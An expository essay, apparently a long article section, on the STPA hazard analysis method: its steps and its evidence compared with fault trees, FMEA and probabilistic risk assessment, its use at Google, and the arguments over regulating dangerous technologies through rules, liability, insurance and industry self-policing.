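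The labels in brackets let a reader trace any requirement back to its reason. The ban on braking during takeoff comes from an unsafe control action that leads to H-4.3, a part of H-4, which can lead to deaths (L-1). If someone later proposes changing the autobrake, the engineers can see which hazards to reconsider without repeating the whole analysis. The links also help analysts catch omissions, because if a plainly dangerous command leads to none of the listed hazards, the list is probably missing one.

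Keeping these links up to date is laborious in a large project. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) presents a tool based on a language model to help.

### Counting the contexts

In early applications of STPA, analysts had only the four types to guide them and found the contexts as best they could. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, set out a more systematic procedure. He expresses an unsafe control action as four elements:

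(source, type, control action, context)

The source is the controller. The type is either "provided" or "not provided", and questions of timing go into the context. In this notation, one of the autobrake's entries is

(autobrake, provided, brake, normal takeoff)

To count as unsafe, the combination must also be able to cause one of the listed hazards.

Thomas then splits the context into variables, each with a set of possible values, so that a computer can list every combination. An earlier report with the same title, by Thomas (2012), shows this with the command to open the doors of a train. There are three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. Each has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Some can be merged, because once the train is moving the other two variables make no difference to the answer:

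| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening the doors hazardous? | Contexts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Yes | 4 |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | 2 |
| Stopped | No | Not at platform | Yes | 1 |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | 1 |

The first row includes a hard case, a fire on a moving train. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous because he assumes passengers can escape into the next carriage, so the train's designers have to provide that escape route.

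Failing to open the doors can be hazardous too, so the eight contexts give 16 combinations to consider. The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), which makes 64. In general,

combinations = 2 × number of commands × (values of variable 1 × values of variable 2 × ...)

Each further variable with two values doubles the total, so adding whether somebody is standing in the doorway raises it to 128. In a more detailed version in the thesis, the controller relies on ten sensor readings. With two values each, these give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts for a single command.

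Analysts can reduce the number of cases by working at a higher level. For example, they can use "emergency" for anything that requires an evacuation and distinguish between fire, smoke and toxic gas later. They can also write general rules that a program applies to fill in a large table. But careless simplification can hide a danger. If the only values for a door are "open" and "closed", the analysis omits the case where it is partly open.

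A formal table also lets a program find contexts in which no choice is safe. The requirements must forbid a command in any context where giving it causes a hazard, and mandate it in any context where withholding it does. If giving and withholding the command both cause hazards in the same context, no set of requirements can satisfy both conditions.

Thomas studied a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. He defined 16 contexts using four variables: whether a tube in the generator had ruptured, whether the pipe supplying its water leaked, whether the pipe carrying its steam leaked, and whether the other cooling systems could cope. In seven contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. All seven combined inadequate cooling with at least one rupture or leak. A program can flag such a conflict but usually can't resolve it. After consulting nuclear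 engineers and regulators, Thomas assumed that the valve should stay open if the tube had ruptured but neither pipe leaked, and close in the other six cases. He asked for experts to check this assumption.

People also have to decide which combinations are hazardous. Thomas calls this "a trimming exercise", since engineers only have to delete harmless entries from a list that already contains all the dangerous ones. As he acknowledges, the list contains them all only if the engineers chose the right variables and values. The early hazard analysis of pacemakers assumed an adult patient, and having a computer list every combination of variables would not have improved it if the patient's age was not one of those variables.

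### Step 4: loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how things could go wrong. A controller might issue an unsafe command because it has physically failed, because its algorithm or procedure is flawed, because another controller has given it an unsafe instruction, or because its process model is wrong.

Leveson and Thomas give one scenario in which an armed autobrake does not brake on landing. The anti-skid system can make the wheel speed readings drop to zero for a moment, and the computer then wrongly registers the aircraft as already stopped.

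In another scenario, the computer treats the aircraft as still in the air because it has received no touchdown signal. The analyst then has to explain why. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly. Filtering may have delayed the wheel speed reading, or a crosswind landing may have produced conflicting signals, much as in Moscow in 2012. A sensor or switch may also have failed.

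A hazard can also arise when the controller gives the right command. The autobrake may command the brakes to engage after a leak has drained the hydraulic pressure, or after an earlier command has put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the computer. The brakes may also engage properly while the aircraft keeps sliding. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could cause the same problems, for example by faking the wheel speed signal.

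Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing the analysis to a list of causes such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power". A list presents each cause separately, so analysts can miss those that do harm only in combination.

This step depends most on the analyst's knowledge, and it has no obvious end. The handbook's list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal ends with "etc." Thomas criticised fault trees for lacking a rule about when to stop, and the same criticism applies here. The Mars Polar Lander shows why this step matters. The experts who reviewed its design had thought of a premature touchdown signal, but they lacked a scenario detailed enough to show how one would get past the software's safeguards.

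In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) has since proposed a formal structure for scenarios, like the one for unsafe control actions, to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to see. Thomas (2024) reports in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that the approach had already been tested for eight years.

### People and organisations

STPA treats human controllers the same way as computers. The flight crew can switch off the brake computer, so this command gets its own row in the table. It is unsafe for the crew to leave the computer on when the brakes are behaving abnormally. It is also unsafe to switch it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs protection from skidding, or before automatic braking has finished. The last column is empty because switching off has no duration.

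The scenarios then have to explain why a competent crew might do any of this. In the handbook's example, the brakes malfunction and a fault indication appears. The crew leave the computer on because their procedures don't tell them to switch it off, and calling this "pilot error" would leave those procedures unchanged.

Thomas gives the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery as a real case of the same kind. Operators had released hydrocarbons into the open air through a stack, although the standard procedure required a different venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this shortcut because it made startup much quicker, and it had worked many times before. An analyst who didn't know this might treat the release as a random lapse.

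The constraints on people look like those on software. For example, the crew must not switch off the computer during automatic braking. Engineers can program a constraint into a computer, but with a crew they have to rely on training, procedures and cockpit design, any of which may not work as intended.

Managers, airlines and regulators can be controllers too. Rising and Leveson recommend analysing the organisation that builds a rocket alongside the rocket itself, so that engineers can design suitable controls for both. Thomas's four elements also fit an official decision. At Walkerton, for example, one unsafe control action was

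(environment ministry, not provided, follow-up inspection, *E. coli* in treated water)

This is easy to write after the accident, but an analyst working in 1998 would have had to include the ministry in the control structure and doubt that it would do its job. Both steps are part of STPA, but the ministry might not have welcomed the analysis.

### What the method leaves out

The control structure shows who can command and inform whom, but not where things are. Two hydraulic pipes look the same on the diagram whether they run side by side or on opposite sides of the aircraft, although a single fire could destroy both much more easily if they were side by side. Leveson and Thomas say that the model does not usually capture physical proximity or the spread of fire, so engineers need other methods for those. The diagram is also not a simulation, so it cannot show how many metres a particular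 aircraft needs to stop.

STPA deliberately leaves out probability. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* announced an MIT report that had applied STPA to the wheel-brake example in ARP 4761, an aviation industry standard for safety assessment. The handbook quotes two of the standard's sample requirements. The chance of losing all wheel braking during a landing or abandoned takeoff must be below 5 in 10 million per flight, and the chance of one wheel braking undetected during takeoff, without locking, below 5 in a billion. Leveson and Thomas think such targets may have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates, but they argue that nobody can show that a system full of software meets them. STPA instead produces requirements without probabilities, such as that the autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff.

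Thomas goes further, arguing that giving a flawed requirement any probability other than 0 or 100 per cent shows only that the engineers do not yet know whether it is safe, and that they should spend their time finding out. Leveson and Thomas add that real projects have often wrongly dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though they had plausible causes.

Engineers disagree about whether the benefits of leaving out probabilities outweigh the drawbacks. Because every entry traces back to a loss, a team can rank its findings by how bad the outcome would be, but it cannot tell from the analysis whether a scenario is likely to occur every month or once in the life of the fleet. A team with a hundred scenarios and money for ten changes will need another way to choose between those that lead to equally serious losses.

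## Does the method find what others miss?

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods such as fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. They claim that in all of these evaluations STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In a set of slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson puts the number of evaluations in the hundreds and says that all of them favour STPA.

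The handbook makes this claim about every comparison, but its only support is a footnote to talks at MIT's own workshops. At least one comparison contradicts the claim.

### Comparisons with older methods

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) examines a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author applied STPA, and another applied failure modes and effects analysis to the same documents without looking at the first analyst's results.

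STPA produced 22 hazards and the older method 21. Most of these "hazards" are malfunctions, such as a missing signal, and are closer to what the handbook calls unsafe control actions. STPA missed eight of the older method's 21. The paper reports nine that only STPA found, but its list of matches gives 11, because two of the STPA entries each cover two of the older method's.

The eight that STPA missed count against the handbook's claim. They include a failure to return braking to the driver and an attacker posing as a sensor, both of which STPA should be good at finding. A better analyst would probably have found them with STPA, but might also have found more with the older method. Because only one person used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method.

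STPA was better at explaining causes, especially delayed or missing messages between parts. The two methods did about equally well on software, although STPA's developers had argued that the older methods could not identify software errors.

A Finnish case comes closer to supporting the handbook. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power*, applied STPA to a backup system that keeps spent nuclear fuel under water. The plant's existing risk model drew on 40 ways that 27 components could fail, plus four operator errors. STPA identified all the component failures, as well as scenarios similar to the operator errors.

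STPA also covered operator error in more detail. The existing model has a single probability for operators not realising that they need the backup system or not managing to run it. The STPA scenarios include reasons for these failures, such as an operator following the wrong procedure and connecting the pump to an empty tank. Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system was simple, with manual valves and no automatic control, so it was not where one would expect STPA to help most.

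Other results are more favourable. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than Functional Hazard Analysis, which examines how each of a system's functions could go wrong. Teikari reviewed four methods for the Finnish research centre VTT and found that, in some systems, STPA had revealed faults that traditional methods had missed.

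Several of the most impressive comparisons come from STPA's developers and their collaborators, as Sulaman and colleagues point out. In one, an STPA analysis of a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. Another, of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, identified all the causes in the fault trees used for its certification, plus others in software and system design. I would not dismiss these results, because they come from real projects that professionals had already analyzed. But the STPA analysts did their work after the original analyses, and they had an interest in promoting their method.

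A blind test would be better evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US utilities, ran one on a system that pumps cooling water into a reactor at high pressure. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe it as a test of which methods could identify "the accident". Leveson and Thomas may mean this study when they write that, in some cases, only STPA found the cause of an accident that nobody had told the analysts about. They don't name the cases.

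EPRI's own conclusion was more modest. According to a meeting summary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, no single method was sufficient and analysts had to combine several, with STPA as one of four main approaches. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can be the only one to find a particular accident and still miss other problems.

### Google's outages

Google has since tested STPA on software for much longer. In its first published pilot, in 2021, two engineers found defects in an existing service. They judged that doing the analysis before launch would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

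*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a later example of a flaw the method can find, in a system that sends road closures to Google Maps. The system receives lists of closed roads from outside organisations, compares each new list with the previous one, and sends Maps only the differences. Suppose 25th Street first appears on today's list, but the update to Maps fails. The street is on tomorrow's list too, so the comparison shows no change, the system never tries again, and drivers still see the road as open.

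Every component works as its designers intended. The flaw is in the software's process model, in which Maps matches the last list, and there is no feedback to correct that model when it is wrong. Leveson's theory predicts this kind of error, and a search for broken parts could easily miss it.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) reports that such analyses have found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one Google engineer has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of critical systems over five years. A company would probably not use a method for this long if it found nothing. But both accounts come from enthusiasts inside the company, and they don't report what another method would have found in the same systems.

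### Does it prevent accidents?

Finding a scenario helps prevent an accident only if the scenario could really happen and someone fixes the problem in time. A long list of scenarios can include many remote possibilities, which add work without improving safety.

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) say in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* that STPA prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region. This is hard to check because the outage never happened. They also say that STPA several times identified flaws weeks before those flaws caused major outages. These cases are better evidence that the scenarios STPA identified were real, though the warnings did not prevent the outages.

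A 2021 outage at Google shows how much time there can be to act. Google software reduced a service's allocation of computing resources if the service wasn't using them all. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low. The software waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but it never alerted anyone, and the cut went ahead. Falzone and Sloss point out that the system was in a hazardous state for all those weeks, and that engineers looking for such states could have stepped in.

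Evidence from outside Google is thinner. Kim cites a US missile defence system that had already undergone standard hazard analyses when STPA revealed so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months while engineers fixed them. The delay at least shows that the people responsible took the findings seriously. Leveson's slides cite a military programme that escaped harm in the SolarWinds hack, after its STPA analysis had identified the kind of weaknesses the attackers later exploited. This case is weak evidence for STPA, since many organisations that didn't use it also escaped harm.

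The evidence does not include a comparison of accident rates between similar systems with and without STPA. Such a comparison would be very hard in aviation. If a type of accident happens once in a million flights, it takes about three million flights without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that, and detecting an improvement would take many more. The comparison would be easier at Google, because software outages are much more common than air crashes. Google could choose at random which of its services to analyse first and count the outages in each group, but its published accounts report no such trial.

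### Judgement, stopping and cost

STPA depends on judgement at every step, so two analysts may produce different results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to AI developers and acknowledges that others working from the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. It argues that this is normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make the judgements open to inspection.

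That is a fair reply, since a reviewer can see from the diagram that an analyst has left out the maintenance crew, say, and ask why. But someone has to check the diagram, and a reviewer with the same background may overlook the same things. Variation between analysts also weakens the comparisons above. Koivisto notes that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how far the analyst merges similar causes, so if STPA found "more", that may partly reflect how the analyst grouped them. Sulaman and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with teams of three or four analysts, each team using one method. The results would then depend less on one person, but separating the method's effect from the team's would take several teams per method.

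STPA has a clearer stopping point than the handbook's "etc." suggests. According to its developers, Sulaman and colleagues report, the analyst can stop refining a cause once they find an effective way to deal with it. If a cheap interlock removes the danger however it arises, the analyst need not list another 20 ways it could arise. However, the rule assumes that the analyst can tell what is effective. The experts who reviewed the Mars Polar Lander stopped investigating the false touchdown signal because they believed the software already guarded against it.

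On cost, the figures vary too much to support a general claim:

| Analysis | Effort | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US missile defence (Kim) | Two people for three months | None |
| Google's first pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | None |
| Google Maps road closures (Thomas and colleagues) | 26 engineer hours, for seven critical flaws | By Google's estimate, weeks or months of later work avoided |
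| Car collision avoidance (Sulaman and colleagues) | No precise measurement | About the same as the older method |
| Loviisa backup cooling (Koivisto) | No figure | Extra time for little benefit |

Leveson says in her slides that every study that measured resources found STPA cheaper by orders of magnitude. The two independent comparisons in the table do not show this. STPA probably saves money when it catches a flaw before launch, as on Google Maps, but so would any method that caught the same flaw.

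The table also leaves out training. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Beginners found it especially hard to choose the right level of detail for the control structure. Google is now developing a version with short videos and homework, hoping that people will start using STPA on their own systems as they learn.

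### The dispute over probabilities

Nuclear engineers object most to the method's lack of probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment extends fault-tree calculations to a whole plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which combinations of failures would let it continue, and estimate the chance of damage to the reactor core. Finland's nuclear regulator requires such an assessment for every power reactor.

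Leveson thinks the results are unreliable even apart from her objections about independence, software and human error. She cites two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which the results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. Four orders of magnitude is the difference between an accident every century and one every million years. The handbook also describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

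She also says that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing it could not happen. This is a weak argument because someone who studies accidents mostly sees the assessments that went wrong. If an assessment persuades a plant's owner to replace a weak valve, there may be no accident for her to study.

Defenders reply that people have to set priorities. The owners of an existing plant can't fix every scenario, as Koivisto points out, and an assessment shows which components contribute most to the risk. Not all of them accept that software rules out such assessments, either. Ray Torok of EPRI told the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) that analysts could include digital controls and gain useful insights. He argued that faulty software can be safe if the plant can tolerate the faults. But he also reported that utility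 engineers found traditional failure analysis less effective for digital equipment than they would like.

Risk estimates that are far too low can still help in choosing between two designs if the error is about the same for both. That may well be true of two valve arrangements, but it probably isn't when one design relies on valves and the other on new software, and many choices today are of this second kind.

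Cruder scores also have problems. In the car study, the failure modes analyst rated each item from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. The failure to return braking to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attacker posing as a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, despite the maximum rating for severity. But an attacker who has found a weakness can exploit it deliberately, rather than by chance. Sulaman and colleagues give this item as a case where the ranking misleads.

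Klein and colleagues at Google instead rank possible fixes by plotting them by effort and impact, then looking for those that achieve a lot for little work. This gets a team started, but someone still has to judge the impact, and a fix that takes a lot of work and prevents a rare catastrophe could easily stay at the bottom of the list.

Parts of the nuclear industry now use both methods. A guidance document from NEI, the US industry's trade association, combines STPA with insights from probabilistic risk assessment to control design faults in digital safety systems, including faults that could disable several safeguards at once. I think this is the right approach, because valves and pumps have failure records that are worth using. Where there is no record, a probability estimate adds little. Carlucci and colleagues decided against probabilities because a catastrophic loss of control over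 AI has never happened. The danger is that a manager will read the estimate as the risk of the whole system when it covers only the parts whose risk could be quantified.

### Danger in ordinary work

STPA is used to find unsafe control actions in a control structure modelled as people intend it to work, while the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to study the work as people actually do it. The analyst describes each activity, what it needs and what depends on it, and then considers how normal variations in several activities could combine to cause harm, even if no one gives a wrong command. For example, a test may come back a little late on a day when an inspector is in a hurry and a colleague assumes that someone else has checked. Each of these is routine and usually harmless. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM alongside STPA because it can show safeguards wearing away gradually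 without any single control failure. This makes it well suited to studying the drift that Rasmussen described. But FRAM requires good information about everyday practice, which is harder to get than an organisation chart, and its results depend on the analyst's judgement, as STPA's do.

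## Why regulate a dangerous technology from outside?

A hazard analysis can show a company what might go wrong, but the company still has to pay to prevent it. Whether outsiders should be able to force it to pay, or forbid the technology altogether, depends partly on why accidents happen. Perrow's theory, Leveson's theory and research on unusually safe organisations explain accidents differently and lead to different policies.

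### Three theories and their policies

Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He means that they are inescapable, not that they are frequent. His argument for giving up some technologies runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers and operators cannot foresee every way in which small failures may combine.
2. In a tightly coupled system, some unforeseen combination will eventually get past the safeguards before anyone can stop it.
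3. Trying harder will not remove this danger, and extra safeguards add complexity of their own.
4. In some systems, one such accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas.
5. Society should therefore abandon those systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

Perrow's main evidence is Three Mile Island. He also draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from them. Some of Perrow's proposals are not drastic, such as moving dangerous plants away from cities and no longer storing spent fuel in pools on top of reactors.

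The trouble is the word "eventually". Suppose a country runs 100 plants for 40 years, which makes 4,000 plant-years, and each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

If the yearly chance is one in a million, the result is about 0.4 per cent. An accident is "inevitable" at either rate if one waits long enough, but the argument for abandoning the technology is far weaker at the lower rate. We cannot tell from Perrow's theory which rate applies.

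Perrow also concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not normal accidents in his sense. In each, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. These accidents are awkward for a theory of unavoidable accidents, but they help the case for regulation because somebody could have prevented them.

Researchers in California were more hopeful. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets under severe time pressure. They and their colleagues also studied air traffic control and electricity grids. They found that these organisations put safety first, know their technology thoroughly, worry about small failures and let the people with the most relevant knowledge make decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking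 sailor can abort a landing. On this view, good operators can manage dangerous systems, and detailed rules from above may get in their way.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for fleet size or hours flown. Over the same decades, the Navy introduced angled flight decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems, so good organisation cannot explain the whole drop.

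Leveson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and described what they did. Without comparing them to similar organisations with bad records, nobody can tell which practices made the difference. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, when a captain can postpone an exercise in bad weather, and their technology changed slowly. A company racing to sell a new product has neither advantage. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between theory and practice even in air traffic control, one of the original examples.

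The sailor's authority is a special case too. Aborting a landing at sea is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to know what else is going on. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. No pilot can solve that problem alone, because it requires changing the procedures or the runways.

Leveson and colleagues also reject Perrow's third premise. Backup equipment does add complexity, but designers can instead replace a toxic material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, or fit an interlock. Whether a plant is too dangerous depends on its design, so they would identify the constraints that keep it safe and make sure someone enforces them at every level.

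Their best example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which began after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. In the 45 years to 2009, the Navy lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity. But SUBSAFE is a single programme chosen for its good record, and they criticise the other researchers for relying on that kind of evidence. They acknowledge that SUBSAFE has a narrow aim and that the Navy has no competitors. Even if safety requires someone to enforce constraints at every level, that does not mean a government official must do it.

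### The economic case

The usual argument for a regulator starts from incentives. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out the basic model. Let x be what a company spends on safety, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total

x + p(x)h

is as small as possible. A company that had to bear all the harm would want the same thing and would choose the right amount of safety without any regulator. The economic case rests on reasons why companies do not bear it all.

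One reason is that accidents often harm people who have no dealings with the company. The people living near the Bhopal plant were not Union Carbide's customers and could not bargain with it over safety. The law can make a company compensate victims, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It reduces the expected harm by $9 million a year, so it is worth buying. But if the company is worth only $100 million, that is the most it can lose, and the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $0.9 million a year. A purely self-interested owner would not buy it. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

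Few customers can know exactly how dangerous a product is. If they could, they would pay less for dangerous products, and manufacturers would have a reason to make them safer. But an airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software, and inspecting the parts would not be enough anyway, because safety is an emergent property of the whole system.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that pays for a safeguard its customers can't see has higher costs and gets no credit for it. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. In the 1950s, children playing in discarded refrigerators were suffocating because the doors would not open from the inside. Manufacturers insisted that they could not afford safer latches. In 1956 Congress passed a law requiring them, and manufacturers switched to magnetic latches, which turned out to be cheaper and more reliable. Not every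 safeguard will pay for itself, but this case is a good reason to be wary of an industry's claims about what a rule will cost.

Competition can encourage caution. Airlines, for example, have a strong commercial interest in safety because people fly less when they fear crashes. The economic case for outside regulation is strongest where the victims are not customers, where an accident could cost more than the company owns, or where the harm is hard to trace.

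### The company as its own controller

The economic case for outside regulation is about what a company wants, whereas the systems-theoretic case is based on the possibility that a company sincerely wants to be safe but is mistaken about whether it is.

Pressure to cut costs and produce more tends to move everyday practice towards danger, as Rasmussen described. The managers who ought to notice this are under the same pressure, and so are the staff who report to them. Every month without an accident seems to confirm that the old safety margins were too generous, so the company's process model drifts along with its practice. If the company is the only controller, nobody is left to notice the drift, so someone outside it needs a separate source of information, a different goal and the power to intervene.

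NASA illustrates both halves of this argument. Before the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, its managers said that safety came first, but Leveson and colleagues report that Shuttle employees also received a screensaver counting down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. The researchers later simulated NASA's programme for returning people to the Moon. In the simulation, trying to speed up development caused so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, and it seriously damaged safety. This surprised the managers, which suggests that better information might have corrected their mistake, while a fine would not have.

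But NASA is a government agency, so replacing a private company with a public body does not remove the problem. Regulators also have budgets, deadlines and poor information. At Walkerton, the environment ministry lost much of its staff and missed the danger. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before it had a toxic release. The inspectors returned afterward, found "an accident waiting [to] happen" and fined the company.

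The argument supports independence, and a government agency is only one way to get it. A safety department with its own authority might be enough in some companies. An agency may not be enough anywhere if it has too few inspectors, and it also needs someone to check its work, such as a legislature or a court. The argument fits Leveson's preference for leaving most of the responsibility with companies.

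### Liability and insurance

The main alternative to rules is to let victims sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four points: whether the authorities or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage in knowledge, because it leaves safety decisions to the company, which usually understands its own plant better than an official does. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must visit safe plants as well as dangerous ones. But individual lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

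Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm when victims do not sue or the company cannot pay. Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only a quarter of victims can prove who harmed them, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive. But higher damages work only if the company can pay them, so they are little use against a catastrophe that does several times more harm than the company is worth.

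Negligence, the usual legal standard, has another gap. A company pays only if it took too little care, so once it has taken reasonable care, it can expand a dangerous activity without paying for the accidents that still happen. Courts never consider Perrow's question of whether to run such a plant at all. Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, does not have this gap, but courts mostly reserve it for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

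In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little and companies escape too many of the costs of the harm they cause. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to deal with dangers the regulator has missed.

Regulation can encourage new technology. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit discourages useful innovation. If complying with a safety standard reduces or removes a company's liability, the company can invest with more confidence. But if the standard is too weak, the company also loses its incentive to do better.

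Insurers could in theory act as private regulators. If an insurer can observe how careful a company is, it will charge the company less for being safer. If it can't, the cover weakens the company's incentive to be careful, so insurers typically leave the company with part of the risk. An insurer must also want to monitor safety. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier buildings, because it wanted more premiums to invest. More fires and explosions followed, but the company still profited overall. This is only one company, but it shows that an insurer can lose interest in safety when safety is less profitable.

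### Policing by the industry

After Three Mile Island, the companies that run US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help oversee safety across the industry. They had reason to watch each other because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A poor review from the institute also costs a plant money, because the reviews affect its insurance.

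The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example of an industry policing itself. The US presidential commission on the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico recommended it as a model for offshore drilling. But INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down, so we cannot tell from its record how well self-policing would work without a regulator.

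Offshore drilling is a less encouraging example. The investigation of the Macondo blowout found that the industry had no standards for cementing wells, which is critical to safety. Oil companies had been unable to agree even on weak guidelines for managing safety. Drillers could also be hurt by each other's accidents, as they learned when the government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf after the blowout. Before the blowout, this shared interest in safety had evidently not been enough to make them cooperate.

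### Capture and delay

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery. A company may gain or lose a fortune from a single rule, while each member of the public has little at stake and pays little attention. Officials also depend on companies for technical information and may hope to work for them later. The US Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

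Regulators can also be too willing to accept reassuring paperwork. Perrow describes the sociologist Lee Clarke's work on "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody has experience of handling. One was a plan for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. Such plans rest on unrealistic assumptions, but they help organisations win approval for dangerous projects.

*Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) discusses several accidents in regulated industries, including the 2010 Macondo blowout, which killed 11 people, and the explosion that killed 29 at New Zealand's Pike River mine the same year. These cases prove that regulators can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody can compile a similar list of accidents that inspectors prevented. Regulatory capture is also a poor argument for self-policing, since an industry that can dominate a public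 agency can surely dominate a body that it pays for and runs. It is a better argument for having separate agencies promote and regulate a technology, as Congress did when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

Delay is harder to fix. Leveson treats the years it can take to write or change a standard as a time lag in the control loop, like the lag between turning on a heater and feeling the room get warmer. If a rule takes five years to write and the industry releases a new design every year, the rule will apply to a design five generations after the one its writers studied. Engineering X's *Regulation fit-for-complexity* adds that many risks cross national borders, so no single regulator can fully address them.

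Leveson says the common remedy is to delegate decisions to people lower down, who find out sooner what is happening. When technology changes quickly, companies may have to add to the official rules or adapt them. But this gives more discretion to the people whose drift the regulator is meant to catch. Leveson therefore requires those at the top to state clearly what matters and get feedback on whether it is being achieved. She notes that the reports on the losses of the Milstar satellite, the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander all criticised a badly managed change from close "oversight" of contractors to looser "insight".

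Control engineers can also handle a slow feedback loop by predicting a problem and acting before the feedback arrives. Regulators do something similar when they require a licence before anyone builds a plant. This means they don't have to wait for an accident before acting, but it can delay the technology, as critics say happened with nuclear power.

### Did the NRC stop nuclear construction?

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Critics often blame this collapse on the NRC, especially on the rules it introduced after Three Mile Island.

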